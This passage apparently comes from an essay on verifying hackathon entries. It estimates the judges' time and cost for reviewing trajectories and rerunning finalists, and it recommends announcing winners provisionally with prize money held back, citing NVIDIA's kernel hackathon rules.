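Long trajectories could easily take ten minutes each instead of five, which would bring the total to 21.5 hours. The reruns would also take ten machine-hours, or two hours on five machines, with three runs per finalist and the 20-minute limit from the Indian rules.

Six judges would need 2 hours and 45 minutes to do 16.5 hours of work. The San Francisco event had only that long between the start of judging and the announcement of the winners, and the pitches had to fit in that time too. An organiser with a similar schedule could close entries three hours earlier, or hold the ceremony on time and finish checking afterwards. At $100 an hour, the judges' time would cost $1,650, about 5% of the San Francisco event's main prizes.

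**Organisers should announce the winners provisionally.** They can still hand out trophies on the day, but should hold back the prize money for a week or two and publish the entries so that others can examine them. If a winner fails the checks, the next finalist who passed them moves up. The official rules of NVIDIA's kernel hackathon already have a similar provision, under which a winner who doesn't claim the prize in time or breaks any of the rules forfeits it to the next best entry. NVIDIA also has up to 60 days to ship a prize after receiving the winner's paperwork.
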